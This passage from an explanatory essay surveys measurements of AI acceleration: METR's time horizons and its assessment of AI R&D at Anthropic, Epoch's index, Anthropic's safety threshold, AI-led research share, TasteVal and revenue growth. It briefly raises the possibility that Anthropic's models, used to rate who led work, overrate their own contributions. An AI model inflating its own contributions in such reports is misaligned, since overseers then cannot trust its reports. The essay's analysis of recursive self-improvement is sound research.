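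The tasks also have clear goals that a computer can check, unlike much real work. According to METR's *Notes*, project maintainers would have rejected roughly half of recent AI agents' code changes that passed one widely used set of automatic tests. The November update therefore added tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff asked models to design new AI evaluations and found none of the results useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. However, Kinniment and colleagues found improvement on tasks that are hard to score, so these weaknesses may not last.

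### Combined indices and saturated tests

Most other tests give a percentage score, which stops being informative as it nears 100. FrontierMath Tier 4 is the hardest level of a mathematics test run by the research organisation Epoch AI. When it opened in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. In September 2026, according to the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, and Epoch declared the level saturated. A model much better at mathematics could score at most 2.4 points more.

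Epoch's Capabilities Index tries to avoid this problem by combining many tests. It gives each model an ability C, and each test a difficulty D and a slope α, choosing the values that best match the known scores through the formula

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Researchers can then compare two models that never took the same test, as long as other models link the tests together. The formula also implies that the same gain in ability raises a score less as a test nears saturation. If α is 1, an extra unit of ability raises a score from 50% to 73% in the middle of the range, but only from 98.2% to 99.3% near the top. A few faulty questions could hide a gain that small, so the index needs a steady supply of harder tests.

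In April 2026, Epoch AI looked for acceleration in four measures of AI ability and found it in three. Those three mostly cover programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers automatically and companies have concentrated their training, so the acceleration may not extend to work that is harder to check. The fourth, a set of machine-learning problems called WeirdML, showed no acceleration, but it had only about a year of data from before companies began training models to reason at length.

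A combined index still has no natural unit. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, points out that one degree Celsius is the same increase in temperature anywhere on the scale, but nobody knows whether ten points on an AI index always represent the same improvement. The index can rank models fairly well, but anyone who uses it to say that progress has become twice as fast has to assume that every point represents the same amount of progress.

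### Twice as fast at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the most detailed outside study of AI's effect on AI research, makes that assumption. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data. They concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them.

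The public evidence comes mainly from Anthropic's own version of Epoch's index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Alternative analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4, perhaps because the index understated Anthropic's earlier progress, or because Anthropic tunes its models less closely to the tests. The tests behind the index are also increasingly saturated.

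Unreleased models strengthen the case that AI progress is accelerating, because they make it hard to explain recent progress as a single jump in ability. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could fit such a jump, when Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos, with progress at the same rate before and after.

METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration in AI progress, and was confident that faster growth in computing power for training had not caused it. But AI could not yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of model training, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life".

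Readers cannot check much of this because Anthropic withheld most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said that publishing it could help other developers move faster. That reason is plausible, but outsiders would need these figures to judge whether returns to research are high enough for the software loop to keep accelerating. METR took no payment for the work.

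The figure of 1.9 also compares only two periods, so it could reflect either a single doubling of growth's speed in late 2025 or acceleration every month. Garfinkel found the same difficulty in the population record, but new data on AI arrive every few months, so researchers should be able to distinguish the two patterns much sooner.

### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for how much AI speeds up the company's research, which applies whether the company observes the speed-up or expects it. In its public risk report of August 2026, the company said that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) contrasts this with the private version of the report, which put the central estimate just below two. The company thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found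 it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated that one of the report's indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the models of mid-July posed a low catastrophic risk, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Cotra went further in November and wrote that, by her reading of the policy, Anthropic had crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

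On 10 November, in an amended filing for its public share offering, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. It based this on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models. The policy treats expected and observed acceleration alike, but they are very different as evidence because the first is a forecast. METR's main measurement had a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8, so it could not show whether the company was above or below two.

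### How much of the research AI does

Anthropic also tries to measure the feedback loop directly. In a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, it estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised this work. Anthropic used its own models to rate who had led it, and those models may overrate their own contributions or miss the same errors as the systems they are rating.

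The share of work AI leads is also a poor guide to speed. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and people did the other 74% at their old pace, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. If METR's estimate of a twofold acceleration is about right, AI must also be speeding up much of the work that people lead. Mowshowitz quotes the writer Benjamin Todd, who extrapolates from Anthropic's data that AI will lead the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly do nearly all of it by the end of that year. This assumes the last tasks will be no harder to hand over than the first, but METR's judgement tasks suggest some will be harder.

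Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Thomas Kwa of METR calculated what this implies for research productivity. In his simplest case, research depends equally on coding and other work, and output rises with the square root of each. Eight times as much code then makes a researcher about 2.8 times as productive. If coding counts for only a third, the researcher is twice as productive.

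Kwa's calculation assumes that a line of code is worth as much as before, which has become hard to believe. Anthropic said in an October securities filing that Claude wrote over 90% of its code in September, and that daily code per engineer in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 level. Under the square-root formula, researchers would be almost seven times as productive, far above METR's estimate of the company's acceleration. Progress may not speed up as much as researchers' productivity, because computing power is limited and ideas get harder to find. But engineers are probably also producing code that was not worth writing when it took longer.

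In its May 2026 survey, METR asked AI users about speed and value separately, because the two can differ. Someone who uses AI to do extra tasks very quickly may report a huge gain in speed, even if nobody would have bothered to do those tasks without AI.

A controlled trial can measure speed without relying on people's impressions. In METR's *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, 16 programmers worked on 246 real tasks in projects they knew well, with AI randomly allowed or forbidden for each task. They expected AI to make them 24% faster, and afterwards believed it had made them about 20% faster, but they took 19% longer with it. The tools were from when the best time horizon was about an hour, so the result is weak evidence about the speed of programmers in late 2026, but it is still a good reason to distrust surveys. When METR reviewed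 Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, it found that a staff survey in the report provided little evidence, partly because the sample was small and people find such questions hard to answer accurately.

### Choosing experiments, and the time between generations

Computing power for experiments may become the main bottleneck once AI can write all the code. Jaffe and Sherburn's *TasteVal*, from October 2026, measures how well an AI uses limited computing power. Models and people designed experiments and drew conclusions on eight open-ended AI research tasks, while the same coding agent ran everyone's experiments. This separates skill at choosing experiments from skill at programming.

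On eight tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 used computing power for experiments 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt at each task by any of 24 recruited experts. That efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025. If this held across a company's research, it would be like having 2.3 times as many chips for experiments, which would weaken the argument that a fixed stock of chips must stop a software explosion. But eight tasks are a small sample, and success at them does not mean that AI can choose which problems are worth studying. METR found that its staff could use none of the AI-designed evaluations, which suggests that AI is weak at making such choices.

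None of these measures includes the generation time, which in Ord's theory determines whether growth can become singular. Generation time can't be inferred from doubling time, because a loop that doubles an AI's ability in one month has the same doubling time as one that quadruples it in two months, even though the shorter loop lets the next system start sooner. Ord suggests requiring leading companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining (learning from a large body of data) and for later training on problems with checkable answers.

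Release dates are only a rough guide to generation times. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 two and a half months after Opus 4.5, but a company can train several models at once, hold back a finished one, or release one that reuses much of an earlier model's training. If companies reported that generation times had stopped falling while abilities kept rising, that would suggest a fast exponential phase and count against an approaching singularity.

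### Sales, and why doubling times are hard to compare

Revenue measures AI's impact and is hard to saturate. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, finds that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. This apparently superexponential growth doesn't require any single company to accelerate. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold, so the total grew faster as Anthropic's share of it rose. Hanson's growth modes produce acceleration in the same way. The total will stop accelerating once Anthropic dominates it, unless Anthropic's growth speeds up or a faster-growing company appears.

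Revenue is growing eightfold a year, so it doubles every four months. Time horizons double every 3.6 months, and efficiency on TasteVal doubles about every three months. World output takes about 23 years to double at its current growth rate, and by Hanson's estimate it took about 900 years in the farming era. Dividing these two figures by the doubling time for time horizons might suggest that AI is moving more than 70 times as fast as today's economy, or 3,000 times as fast as the farming economy.

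Ratios between the doubling times of different quantities mean very little, because doubling one quantity is not the same achievement as doubling another. With the same models, METR's measure would double every 1.8 months if it reported the square of each task's length, and every 7.2 months if it reported the square root. Comparisons across human history have the same problem when they switch from brain size to population and then to output. It is safer to follow one quantity and check whether its doubling time is falling, though a change in the test can make it seem to fall.

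The table compares the measurements with the main definitions of take-off and with AI Impacts' test for a sudden jump. The answers are least certain for definitions based on what AI could do, because companies report only what they already use it for.

| Definition or test | Closest reading in late 2026 | Has it begun? |
|---|---|---|
| AI begins to improve itself, with people still involved | AI leads 26% of Anthropic's AI research, and METR attributes most of a roughly twofold acceleration to AI | Yes |
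| Good's loop, in which machines design better machines without needing people | AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of training | No |
| Bostrom's start, when AI matches a typical adult across the board | AI is far ahead in mathematics but weak at some tasks that need judgement | Unclear, because its abilities are so uneven |
| Davidson's start for AI research, when AI could readily do 20% of it | AI leads 26% at one company, by its own models' ratings | Probably, at Anthropic |
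| Davidson's start for the whole economy, when AI could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks | Nobody measures this directly | Possibly |
| Economic impact, starting when AI adds about $5 trillion a year | AI has had only a small effect on measured productivity | No |
| Christiano's four-year doubling of world output | Growth of about 3% a year, compared with the 19% needed | No |
| Baumann's start, when autonomous AI does 10% of world economic activity | Most companies use AI lightly or not at all | No |
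| Hanson's local explosion, in which one project outgrows the rest of the world | Progress is about 1.9 times as fast as before at Anthropic and 1.4 times with all developers included | No |
| A jump at least ten years ahead of trend | About one year ahead on Anthropic's index, but several decades ahead on famous mathematics problems | Only in mathematics |
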